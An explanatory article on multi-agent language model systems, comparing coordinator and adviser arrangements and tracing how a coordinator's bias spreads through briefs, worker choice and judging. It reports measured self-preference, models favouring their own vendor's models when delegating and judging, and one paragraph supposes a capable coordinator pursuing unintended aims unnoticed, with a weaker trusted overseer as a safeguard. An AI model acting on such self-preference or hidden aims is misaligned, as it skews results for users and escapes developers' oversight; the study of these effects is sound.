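# Which model should coordinate? Hierarchical orchestration in multi-agent language model systems and the spread of a coordinator's bias

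## What a coordinator model does and how its bias can spread

An AI agent is a large language model that can act as well as write text. The model picks a step, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next step. A multi-agent system sets several agents to work on one task. In many such systems one model, the coordinator, divides the task, hands the parts to other models, the workers, and combines their results into a single answer. Developers also call the coordinator an orchestrator, lead or manager, and a worker a subagent or executor. The developer has to decide which model coordinates. It is less clear than it may seem that this should be the most capable model available, partly because that model might be more useful in another role, and partly because a coordinator's own errors and preferences can affect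 everything that passes through it.

Suppose a bicycle retailer wants a market report on electric cargo bikes. The coordinator receives the request and divides the research among four workers. One looks for sales figures, another for competitors' prices, a third for patents and technical literature, and a fourth for news and regulation. The coordinator writes each worker a brief, which contains its instructions and context, and each worker searches and sends back a page of findings. The coordinator reads the four pages, may ask one worker to search again, and then writes the report, which is all the retailer sees.

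### Origins and layouts

The split between managers and workers is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors in which a "manager" announces a task, other nodes bid for it, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks best. Any node could manage one task while working on another, which Smith intended as a way to avoid bottlenecks and prevent one node's failure from blocking the whole network. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) covers hierarchies alongside teams, coalitions, markets, federations and other ways of organising agents. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) brought the split to language models in March 2023. It had ChatGPT plan the tasks in a user's request, pick a specialist model for each from the public library Hugging Face, pass on the inputs and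 write up the results. ChatGPT was always the manager, an arrangement Smith had designed his protocol to avoid.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four layouts by which agents may send messages to which others, and compares them in 260 configurations.

| Layout | Who exchanges messages | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker with an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
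| Centralised | Each worker with the coordinator only | The coordinator directs the work in rounds and combines the results |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | Each worker with the coordinator, and some workers with each other | The coordinator combines the results after a limited exchange between peers |

A centralised system with four workers has four channels, all ending at the coordinator, while a decentralised system of four peers has six, one between each pair. The difference matters when one worker's finding bears on another's. If the worker on prices sees a sudden drop that a new subsidy might explain, it can alert the worker on regulation only through the coordinator, which has to notice the connection and pass it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers,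 uses a similar research team as its example of work better done without a coordinator. The agents write to a shared store instead, so if the agent on academic literature finds a researcher whose company is worth investigating, the agent on industry reports sees this immediately. The guide still recommends starting with a coordinator for most uses, since that handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that clear authority reduces the indecision that can arise among equals.

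Coordinators in the same layout can also have very different powers. Kim and colleagues list differences in how the coordinator aggregates outputs, whether it may override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds and what ends the work. A coordinator that rewrites four pages into a report has far more room to impose a slant than one that counts votes.

### Kinds of bias

"Bias" in these systems can mean four different things, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Social stereotypes are biased assumptions about groups of people, as when the cargo-bike report assumes that the buyers are mothers. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour itself, its own outputs or models of its own family. Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than by chance, which makes each model a poor check on the other. Slanted framing is wording a question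 so that it assumes part of the answer, as when the retailer asks whether demand will grow and the question becomes "how fast will demand grow?"

Bias is inherited when it passes from the coordinator to other agents or to the final result. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) describes three steps in the spread of stereotypes that also apply to other kinds of bias. Bias emerges when one agent settles on a biased answer, propagates when a second agent moves towards that answer during the exchange, and is amplified when the answer comes to dominate the group. Bias may spread partly because later agents in a chain treat the first agent's reasoning as confirmation, as they did in the experiments of *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), where mixing different models did not fix the problem.

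### The coordinator's five decisions

A coordinator decides how to divide the task, which workers to use, what to write in their briefs, how to judge and combine their results, and when to stop. Zhang (2026) lists nearly the same five decisions in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train such systems, except that the first is whether to create a worker at all.

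The coordinator decides what the workers examine when it divides the task. If it assigns no worker to repairs and returns, the report omits a major cost even though every sentence in it may be true, so checking the text line by line would not reveal the omission. Training does not easily correct this either because, as Zhang explains, once the coordinator has created a worker, nobody observes how the task would have gone without it. The reward for the final result therefore doesn't show whether the division was useful or needless.

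The choice of workers can be biased before the coordinator compares any models. In HuggingGPT, Shen and colleagues filtered the candidates by task type, ranked them by number of downloads, and showed ChatGPT only the top few, which favours models that are already popular. A coordinator can also favour its own vendor's models. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eleven models from seven vendors coordinate, each free to delegate to the other ten, and compared how often a coordinator picked its own vendor's models with the rate expected by chance. That rate is (k − 1)/(N − 1) for a vendor with k of the N models, or 20% for a vendor with three of the eleven. GPT-5.5 chose its own vendor at 3.65 times the chance rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.85 times and Gemini-3-Flash at 1.48 times. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose its own vendor less often than chance,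 at 0.70 times the rate. Some of these ratios are based on few delegations (52 for GPT-5.5, 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and a high ratio is not an error if the vendor's models suit the work.

The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that coordinators chose workers on merit. When they knew only the other models' names, they picked the one with the best record on the relevant skill 14.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random pick among ten. The figure fell to 7.5% when they were given descriptions compiled from vendors' own model cards and public leaderboards, and rose to 29.5% when they could look up measured pass rates. Yet the average quality of the finished tasks barely changed under any of these conditions. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because coordinators delegated so seldom, at most 0.41 times per task on average. A coordinator can therefore be biased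 in its choice of workers without affecting the final score, at least while it does most of the work itself.

A worker often knows only what is in its brief. In DecisionBench, the worker receives the coordinator's description of the subtask and its own standing instructions, but none of the earlier exchange. A worker told to document the growth in demand for cargo bikes will report growth in good faith, because it never saw the retailer's question and can't compare the brief with it. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, make the general point that the planning model shapes the executing model's options, how many steps it takes and how it fails.

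Coordinators seem weakest at judging and combining work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. To isolate coordination, it barred them from using tools or answering by themselves. A language model graded how well each one divided, delegated and combined work. Combining consistently scored lowest, and weaker models struggled with it most. Coordinators may also favor models from their own family when judging work. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how other models had handled customer complaints, and every judge gave its largest advantage to outputs from its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. A coordinator with this bias in both delegating and judging would assign work to related models and then overrate the results. Vague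 standards make this easier. Anthropic warns that a checking model with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

Researchers have paid the least attention to how a coordinator decides when to stop. Among the works he collected up to May 2026, Zhang found none that trains a coordinator to make this decision. The systems stop after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirms the answer. A market report has no such check. A coordinator that expects demand to grow may stop as soon as three pages agree with it and keep searching when they do not. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it can bias a conclusion even when every finding is accurate.

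### The case for the strongest model in charge

The usual argument is that planning errors do the most damage. If a worker misreads a price, one figure is wrong, but a bad plan spoils the work of all four workers, however well they carry it out. The SwarmBench results fit this argument, since all ten coordinators drew on the same pool of worker models and the average score still ranged from 25.2 with the small Qwen3-30b-a3b as coordinator to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. On MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records and often requires choosing the right query, Jiang and colleagues found that a larger planning model added 29 percentage points, while a larger executing model added 3. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) goes further and describes multi-agent systems in general as planner-limited.

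Judging also takes skill, according to this argument. Jiang and colleagues added a model that checks the plan before the worker starts. On a benchmark of open-ended tool use, having GPT-5.4 check the plans of GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, raised the team's score from 69.9% to 83.8%. When GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans instead, the score fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. They conclude that a checker helps only if it could have planned better than the planner. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar result for a three-agent search system. With a 7-billion-parameter model in the top-level checking role and 3-billion-parameter models below it, the team nearly matched one made up entirely of the larger model, at 41.8% lower cost. The experiment compares only those two teams, so it doesn't show whether the larger model would have worked equally well in a lower-level role.

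In the teams of Jiang and colleagues, the executing model read roughly 200 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) as the planning model wrote, and cost a median of six times as much per task. If planning costs $1 and execution $6, tripling the planner's price raises the total from $7 to $9, while tripling the executor's price raises it to $19. On these figures, an expensive model adds less to the total as coordinator than as executor. But the planner in these experiments writes a plan for one executor and does not merge the results of several. A coordinator that reads every worker's findings and directs several rounds will use far more tokens, and *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* puts the point at which coordination overhead begins to erode the advantage of planning at about 15% of all tokens.

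### The case against

On some tasks, a team gains more from a stronger executor than from a stronger coordinator. The clearest evidence comes from FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents, on which Jiang and colleagues tried a small and a large version of the same model as planner and as executor. The team scored 28.7% with the small version in both roles, 20.0% with a large planner and a small executor, 60.0% with a small planner and a large executor, and 57.3% with the large version in both roles. Averaged over the two orders in which the upgrades could be made, upgrading the planner lowered the score by 5.7 points and upgrading the executor raised it by 34.3. A better executor also helped more in mathematics and open-ended tool use, but a better planner helped more with medical records, so putting the strongest model in charge does not suit every task.

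Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* that a fixed assignment can waste a strong model on routine work or limit a demanding role with a weak one. Their method searches for a suitable model and instructions for each role. In a centralised system, it averaged 70.40 over five benchmarks, against 69.79 for the best team using only the strongest model, and cost 85.2% less to run. The gain in quality is too small to rely on, but the large saving supports matching models to roles, without favouring either the coordinator or the workers.

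All messages also pass through the coordinator, which is a weakness however good the coordinator is. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which the security worker finds a flaw in the login system that changes the architecture worker's analysis. The coordinator has to recognise the dependency and pass the finding on, and after several such handoffs critical details tend to get lost in summaries. If the coordinator fails completely, everything stops. A stronger model will probably recognise more of the dependencies, but it will still work from summaries, because workers condense their findings to keep the coordinator's context short.

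A capable model can still be untrustworthy. It can plan well and yet send work to its maker's other products or pursue an aim its developers never intended, and greater skill would help it do either unnoticed. The evidence on self-preference shows no simple relation between capability and bias. GPT-5.5 had the highest ratio of any coordinator in DecisionBench, while the related GPT-5 was the least partial judge of complaint handling. Some safety designs put a weaker but more trusted model in charge of a stronger one.

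The remaining objection is that one model's errors reach everything, and a little arithmetic shows how much this can matter.

### A misframed task

Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20% of the time independently of the others, and the coordinator takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two workers are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%, or if all three are, which happens with probability 0.8%. The coordinator is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one worker alone.

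Now let the coordinator misframe the question 10% of the time, and let the misframing mislead all three workers. If c is the coordinator's error rate and m the error rate of the vote, the system errs at the rate

c + (1 − c) × m = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.104 = 19.4%.

That is barely better than the 20% error rate of a single worker that reads the user's question directly. Cutting each worker's error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the vote's error rate to 0.7%, but the system still errs 10.7% of the time. With nine workers at the original 20%, the system errs 11.8% of the time. Adding or improving workers cannot bring the total below 10%, because the coordinator's error rate sets that minimum.

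However, the coordinator is not always the part to improve first. With the original three workers, a perfect coordinator would reduce the error from 19.4% to 10.4%, almost exactly what the better workers achieve under the flawed coordinator. The coordinator's error floor becomes decisive later, once the workers are good and the coordinator's mistakes account for nearly all the remaining errors.

This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold in real systems. The first is that workers err independently, which workers built on the same model do not. In the extreme case, where they always fail on the same questions, the vote is no more accurate than one worker and the total error rate rises to 28%. The second is that workers never detect a misframed question. If they caught half of the coordinator's misframings and the coordinator corrected them, the floor would drop from 10% to 5%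 without changing any model. That depends on whether the brief lets a worker detect the problem and whether the worker then reports it.

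## Anthropic's two arrangements: the strongest model as manager or as adviser

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers of rising price and ability, called Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, so a developer who uses more than one tier has to decide which should coordinate. In 2025 the company put a stronger model in charge of cheaper ones. By July 2026 it was recommending both this arrangement and the adviser pattern, in which a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when it needs guidance.

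### The research system of June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a coordinator that received a question and planned how to research it. It saved the plan to an external memory because it would lose older text once the exchange passed 200,000 tokens. It then created workers, typically three to five at a time, and wrote each a brief. The workers searched the web in parallel and returned condensed findings. The coordinator combined the findings and either sent out more workers or stopped. A separate agent then matched the claims in the report to their sources.

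With Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 models as workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test, nearly double its score. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

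Much of this gain probably came from doing more searching. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or about 3.75 times as many as a single agent, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out.

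The 80% and the 90.2% come from different tests, so the 80% isn't the share of the gain that tokens explain. But the single agent clearly did not have a comparable token budget. Anthropic also didn't report results for a team led by Sonnet 4, so the result can't show that the stronger model was the better choice to lead.

The early versions made mistakes in assigning work, which is the coordinator's job. Some created 50 workers for a simple question. When the coordinator gave its workers little more than the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic taught the coordinator to give every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules for the number of workers to the coordinator's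 instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

Human testers noticed that the agents were also biased in their choice of sources, consistently preferring content farms (sites written to rank highly in search engines) to more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Splitting a question among several workers would not have removed this bias, because they all shared it. Anthropic reduced it by adding guidance on source quality to the prompts, so instructions passed down to a team can evidently spread a correction as well as a bias.

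### The strong model as planner

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reported that Anthropic now recommended using Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, mainly to plan, with smaller models carrying out the work. A team with Fable 5 as coordinator and Sonnet 5 models as workers reached 96% of Fable 5's solo score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

Anthropic's guide to this arrangement, *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), divides most agent work into a little planning and judgement and a lot of mechanical reading and doing. The strong model plans and writes up the results, while cheap workers read the web in parallel. Abrams compares the team's actual bills with those of a strong model working alone, and caps the session's spending to stop the coordinator from creating too many workers.

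The coordinator reads the user's request directly but sees most of the evidence only through its workers' reports. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Multiagent orchestration*, each worker has its own conversation history and remembers its earlier work when the coordinator sends it a follow-up question. As coordinator, Fable 5 makes all five of the role's decisions, so its bias could affect any of them. The workers read far more than it does, but they know the request only from its briefs, so they can't check how it understood the request.

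According to the documentation, a developer can either list the agents that the coordinator may use, each with its own model, or let the coordinator define workers as it goes. Workers that the coordinator defines run on the coordinator's own model. If the coordinator is Fable, these workers would also run on Fable, which removes the saving and makes correlated errors more likely.

With dynamic workflows, a newer option from Anthropic, the coordinator writes a program that runs many workers in phases and combines their results. Results pass between workers without going back through the coordinator, so it has fewer chances to distort them in a summary, but also fewer chances to notice that its plan was wrong. It also can't send the workers follow-up messages. Anthropic suggests having a second agent review every document, including those in which the first found nothing. The second agent would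 catch a clause that the first missed, but it wouldn't see a contract that the program left out.

### The strong model as adviser

The adviser pattern dates from April 2026, when Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* presented it as the reverse of a large model directing small ones. The cheaper model runs the whole task and asks the stronger one for help when it faces a decision it can't reasonably solve. The stronger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. In the July figures from The Decoder, Sonnet 5 consulted Fable 5 about once per task. It reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, at 63% of the cost.

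According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the worker sends only a signal that it wants advice. Anthropic's server then gives the adviser the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, every tool result and whatever the worker has written so far. The worker can't summarise the problem or phrase the question, so it can't slant either. The adviser has no tools, and the worker receives its advice without the reasoning behind it.

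| | Strong model as planner | Strong model as adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Reads it and turns it into briefs | Reads it in the worker's transcript |
| The evidence | Sees what the workers report | Sees everything the worker has retrieved so far |
| Control over the work | Divides it, directs the workers and writes the answer | Offers advice that the worker may reject |
| When it takes part | Throughout | When the worker asks |

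The adviser thus has a better view of the evidence than the planner but much less control. Its bias can affect the result only through a worker that has read the user's own words and can compare the advice with what it found. That bias is most able to influence the result early in the task, because Anthropic suggests telling the worker to consult the adviser before it commits to an interpretation. A slanted first answer could shape everything that follows, much as a slanted brief would. The adviser's evidence is also limited to what the worker has found. If Sonnet 5 had searched only the bicycle trade press, Fable 5 would see only those sources and could not run its own search to check.

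How freely the worker can reject advice depends partly on the prompt. In its suggested prompt for coding, Anthropic tells the worker to give the advice "serious weight" and to depart from it if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts it. Passing the worker's own test doesn't prove the advice wrong, according to the prompt, since the test may not check the right thing. If the worker's evidence conflicts with the advice, the prompt instructs it to consult the adviser again. This is sensible if the adviser is usually right, but it gives the stronger model a second chance to persuade the worker of a mistaken view. The July results do not show how often Sonnet 5 rejected advice, or whether it was right to do so.

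Such a mistake may also be hard to find afterwards. The developer can read the advice when Opus 4.8 is the adviser, but the tool encrypts advice from Opus 5.5, so the worker receives the text but the developer's program does not. A developer who suspects a slant then has to infer it from what the worker did next.

The worker's judgement matters most in deciding when to consult the adviser. Workers tend to do so too seldom on coding tasks. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder before the second step raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 percentage points. But on tasks where the worker would normally have waited until its seventh step or later, the same reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, presumably because the adviser had little to read that early. A worker that doesn't detect its own confusion gets no help from an adviser, whereas a planner directs workers whether or not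 they request help.

The tool also rejects any adviser less capable than the worker, which rules out the safety design in which a weaker but more trusted model oversees a stronger one. Because it offers only Claude models, the worker cannot consult another vendor's model, which might make different mistakes.

### What the savings depend on

If Fable 5 alone counts as 1 for both score and cost, the planner arrangement gives 0.96 / 0.46 = 2.09 units of score per unit of cost, and the adviser arrangement gives 0.92 / 0.63 = 1.46. These ratios do not show that the planner arrangement is better, because they come from different kinds of task. BrowseComp questions call for wide searching, which is easy to divide among workers, while a software repair is often one connected piece of work. Anthropic produced both results and reported each arrangement on a benchmark that suits it. A fair comparison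 would run both arrangements on the same tasks.

The ratio is also a poor measure of quality. A model that scored half as well as Fable 5 at a tenth of the cost would have a ratio of 5, even if its market reports were too poor to use. The results don't include a score for Sonnet 5 working alone, so they can't show how much Fable 5 contributed in either role. In April, Anthropic recommended that developers test the cheap model alone, the cheap model with an adviser, and the strong model alone.

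Both arrangements scored below Fable 5 working by itself, so the case for them is that they cost less. Anthropic made a different claim in 2025, when the team beat the strong model. The company sometimes describes the adviser pattern more generously. It told prospective webinar attendees that the pattern often matches "frontier-level results", though it fell about 8% short on SWE-bench Pro.

The saving comes from the gap in price. At the list prices given by Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10, exactly a fifth. Suppose the team uses t times as many tokens as Fable 5 would alone, and Fable 5 handles a share f of them. Leaving aside discounts for repeated text and differences in the mix of reading and writing, the team's relative cost is

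t × (f + (1 − f) / 5).

If the team used as many tokens as Fable 5 working alone, a cost of 46% means Fable 5 handled about a third of them. If the team used twice as many, Fable 5's share was under 4%. The team can't have used more than 2.3 times as many, because the workers alone would then account for the whole 46%. A team that used five times as many tokens would save nothing.

Whether a team saves money therefore depends heavily on the size of the task. The developer blog claudefa.st says each problem in the full BrowseComp test involves reading roughly 31 million tokens, which at list price would cost $310 with Fable 5 and $62 with Sonnet 5. Planning adds little to that cost. But on small tasks, the blog reports that a team costs more than one model doing the whole task.

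The same arithmetic makes the adviser pattern look less favorable. One consultation per task should be a small part of the bill, so most of the 63% was probably spent on Sonnet 5's own work. Sonnet 5 costs a fifth as much per token, so it could have used up to three times as many tokens as Fable 5 needed alone. A cheap model loses much of its price advantage when it needs many more tokens, which is why Lehrburger measures cost per task instead of cost per token.

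Prices have since changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40, while course slides from UT Austin use an illustrative price of $3 and $15 for Sonnet in autumn 2026. At those prices, Sonnet costs three-eighths as much as Fable instead of a fifth. A team that used as many tokens as the strong model alone, with the coordinator using a third of them, would now cost about 58% as much, up from 46%.

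Developers can also save money by running a strong model at lower effort, a setting that controls how much a Claude model deliberates and how many tools it uses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that at low effort this model often costs about as much per task as Opus or Sonnet models and scores higher. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a lower price for rereading stored text, but even at Fable 5's prices it would have been about 40%. That is close to what the adviser arrangement saved, on a different benchmark and with no loss of score.

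Mixed teams also save less from caching. Text that a model has already processed costs much less to process again, but only with the same model. When Fable hands a long document to Sonnet, Sonnet has to process it at full price. If the coordinator waits too long for its workers, its own cached text can expire, which adds the cost of processing it again.

### Doing without workers

Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems*, written after the 2025 research system, advises developers to start with one agent. The company had seen development teams spend months on elaborate designs, then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In its tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks. A model at a fifth of the price saves money only when the system uses less than five times as many tokens, and much of that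 range is higher. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations and likewise found that using several agents adds little when one already does well.

According to the guide, several agents consistently do better than one when irrelevant material would crowd a single agent's context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when the work needs different tools or expertise. Otherwise the burden of coordination usually outweighs the benefits. In one experiment, Anthropic gave planning, programming, testing and review to separate agents, which spent more tokens on coordinating than on the work. It recommends dividing work by the information each part requires, so that the agent that builds a feature also tests it. Market research on Asia and on Europe can go to different agents because neither needs to know what the other is reading.

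Anthropic gives this advice for reasons of cost and quality, but it also bears on bias. Removing a worker also removes a brief that could misframe the question and a summary that could omit something. A single agent has its own biases, but it works from the user's words and the full evidence. However, it lacks the outside check that a separate agent can provide, and Anthropic makes an exception for a worker whose only job is to test the result against clear criteria. Anthropic adds that stronger coordinators can increasingly judge the work themselves, which removes the need for that worker but leaves the coordinator's judgement unchecked.

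A coordinator may not reliably identify which workers were unnecessary. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer describes a session in which two of four workers had to understand the same part of a program for different tasks. The coordinator ranked its own repeated checking of the workers' progress as the largest cost, above the duplicated work. The developer had no token count for each call, so treated this ranking as the coordinator's assessment of its own mistake. Separate bills for each worker, as in Abrams's guide, would have shown whether the ranking was right.

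Anthropic's newest guidance still includes both arrangements. For the adviser pattern, it recommends Opus to keep costs similar or lower and Fable 5.2 for the largest gain in quality, and warns that the benefit shrinks as the worker's ability approaches the adviser's. In the orchestration documentation's examples, Opus 5.5 directs Haiku 5.5 workers in one case and advises Sonnet 5 in another. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists starting more workers than the task needs as a behaviour that developers may have to correct, so the 2025 fault persists in a far more capable model. The same guide recommends Fable 5.2 at low effort for fast, intelligent workers, so the strongest tier can be used at the bottom of the hierarchy as well as the top.

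## Google's comparison of 260 configurations: capability in the coordinator or in the workers

Anthropic's figures don't separate the coordinator's contribution from the workers', because they include no team with the models' roles reversed. Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did reverse the roles, in a small test within a much larger experiment on when a team beats a single agent. The choice of coordinator hardly matters on a task that one agent does better alone, so the question of when to use a team comes first.

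### How the comparison works

The experiment compares a single agent with the four team layouts (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). It uses nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nine models in five layouts make 45 configurations for each of the first four benchmarks. The researchers later added two benchmarks using only eight of the models, because Anthropic had retired one. Each added 40 configurations, bringing the total to 260.

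A centralised team had one coordinator and three workers. In the main comparison all four ran on the same model, so those results measure the value of having a coordinator, not of having a strong one.

Every configuration had the same tools and task instructions, but their budgets matched only loosely. Kim and colleagues aimed to match them by capping total steps, so that each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. But their published settings allow a single agent 10 steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task and centralised teams averaged 27.7.

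*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for judging such comparisons, classes these budgets as only approximately matched and gives a rule for unequal ones. If a team uses more resources than a single agent and does no better, coordination was not worth the extra resources, but if the team does better, the extra computing might explain why. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 published comparisons in which a team had beaten one model answering once, and in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. By this rule, the failures of Google's centralised teams are stronger evidence than their successes.

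### Where a coordinator helped

On average, having a coordinator made almost no difference. Single agents had a success rate of 0.466, compared with 0.463 for centralised teams, 0.477 for decentralised teams, 0.452 for hybrid teams and 0.370 for independent agents. The single-agent and centralised averages match those for the four original benchmarks. Over all six benchmarks, weighted equally, single agents average 0.455 and centralised teams 0.440.

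These averages conceal very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
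| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the same job among three workers. One researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. The team used its budget on messages instead of reasoning.

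The design gave the coordinator three workers for every task, and the PlanCraft result partly reflects that choice. A coordinator allowed to work alone might have crafted the wall itself.

The financial task has separate parts. A single agent searched for news of a merger, looked through company filings in limited depth, and then spent several more turns following leads one at a time. In the centralised team, one worker covered news and regulation, a second covered filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The cargo-bike report would divide in much the same way.

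Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, expresses the cost of dividing an ordered task as a formula. Suppose the task has k steps that each cost s, and the team makes h handoffs. Each handoff costs m for the message and r for the receiver to reconstruct whatever the message left out. The total is

k × s + h × (m + r).

In Banu's illustration, a software repair takes three steps of 100 tokens each. A team also needs two handoffs, each using 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the reconstruction, so it uses 390 tokens where one agent would use 300. The extra 90 tokens help only if one of the specialists can see or do something that the first agent could not. When the parts are independent, a team can save time. One agent needs 24 minutes for three eight-minute reviews, but three agents finish in 10, including two minutes for assigning the work and combining the results.

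Much of the gain on the financial task did not require a coordinator, though. Independent agents beat the single agent by 57%, about seven-tenths of the centralised team's improvement, and decentralised teams beat it by 74.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from parallel research, and some may come from doing more research in total, since teams generally took more turns. A coordinator still helped on this task, where the centralised layout was the best of the five. On BrowseComp-Plus, decentralised teams improved on the single agent by 9.2%, while centralised teams barely improved on it.

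### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's instances. They explain that a good single agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the team's coordination overhead stays the same.

The threshold comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's success rate from the model, the task and several measures of coordination. In this regression, the effect of adding agents depends on the single-agent baseline:

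effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × baseline.

The baseline here is in standard deviations from its average. The effect falls to zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. (The average baseline was itself about 46%, so the crossing point should be slightly higher.)

The threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient is exactly −0.236, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 coefficient is statistically significant in the simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the similarity between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

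Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single-agent baseline by itself remains significant after the correction. But that coefficient doesn't support a threshold, because it is positive and means only that configurations do better on tasks where single agents also do well.

 

The researchers published every model's score on the two later benchmarks, which allows a more direct check. In all eight cases where a single agent scored above 45%, a centralised team built on the same model scored lower. In the nine cases below 45%, the centralised team did better in five, the same in two and worse in two, so a low baseline left room for a coordinator to help but didn't ensure that it would. For instance, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 mini fell from 30% to 15% on Terminal-Bench.

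Each of these scores rests on only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five points. Chance could also produce part of the pattern, because a single agent that was lucky on its 20 tasks will tend to look better than a team, and an unlucky one worse, even if the team makes no difference.

Results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus are consistent with diminishing returns. The models had the same score on an index of general capability, but those that did better on this task alone gained less from a coordinator and workers. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.45 to 0.48, Gemini 3 Pro from 0.36 to 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.34 to 0.48. The regression predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, but they were not the best layout for any of them.

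*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found a similar tendency in customer service. The single agent was both more accurate and cheaper in 11 of the 12 comparisons with cost figures. The exception was GPT-5 nano. In a rerun with a different simulated customer, the single agent succeeded 37.3% of the time and the team's success rate was 10 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 19.3 points. This is one result favouring the team among many comparisons, so it is weak support for any particular threshold.

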